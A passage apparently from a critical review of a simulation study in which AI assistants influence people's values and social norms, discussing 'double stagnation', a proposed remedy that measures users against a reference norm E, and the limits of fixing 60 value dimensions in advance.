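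The delay matters more if people's values also influence the norms. Suppose each responds to the other equally quickly. Without assistants, society would then change at half the speed that outside forces, such as new inventions, would otherwise produce. The fraction would fall to a third with the default assistants and to a sixth with $\alpha = 0.4$. The researchers call this double stagnation.

As a remedy, the paper proposes assistants that reduce their influence and update faster when a person's values are far from $E$. This works in the simulation, where the researchers set $E$ themselves, but nobody can look up the right values for a real society. Someone far from the prevailing norms may be out of date or may be a reformer. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, yet its measure of utility counts any distance from $E$ as a loss.

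The model also fixes the 60 dimensions in advance. A person's concern for privacy could rise or fall along one of them, but the simulation can't represent privacy acquiring a new meaning, as it did in the discussions of Google Glass. Kudina is interested in this second kind of change.

$E$ gives the model a standard that is separate from both the person and the assistant, at least while norms change for outside reasons. Once norms also depend on people's values, $E$ partly reflects the assistants' influence. The proposed remedy would then measure each person against norms that 1,000 assistants had helped to set.
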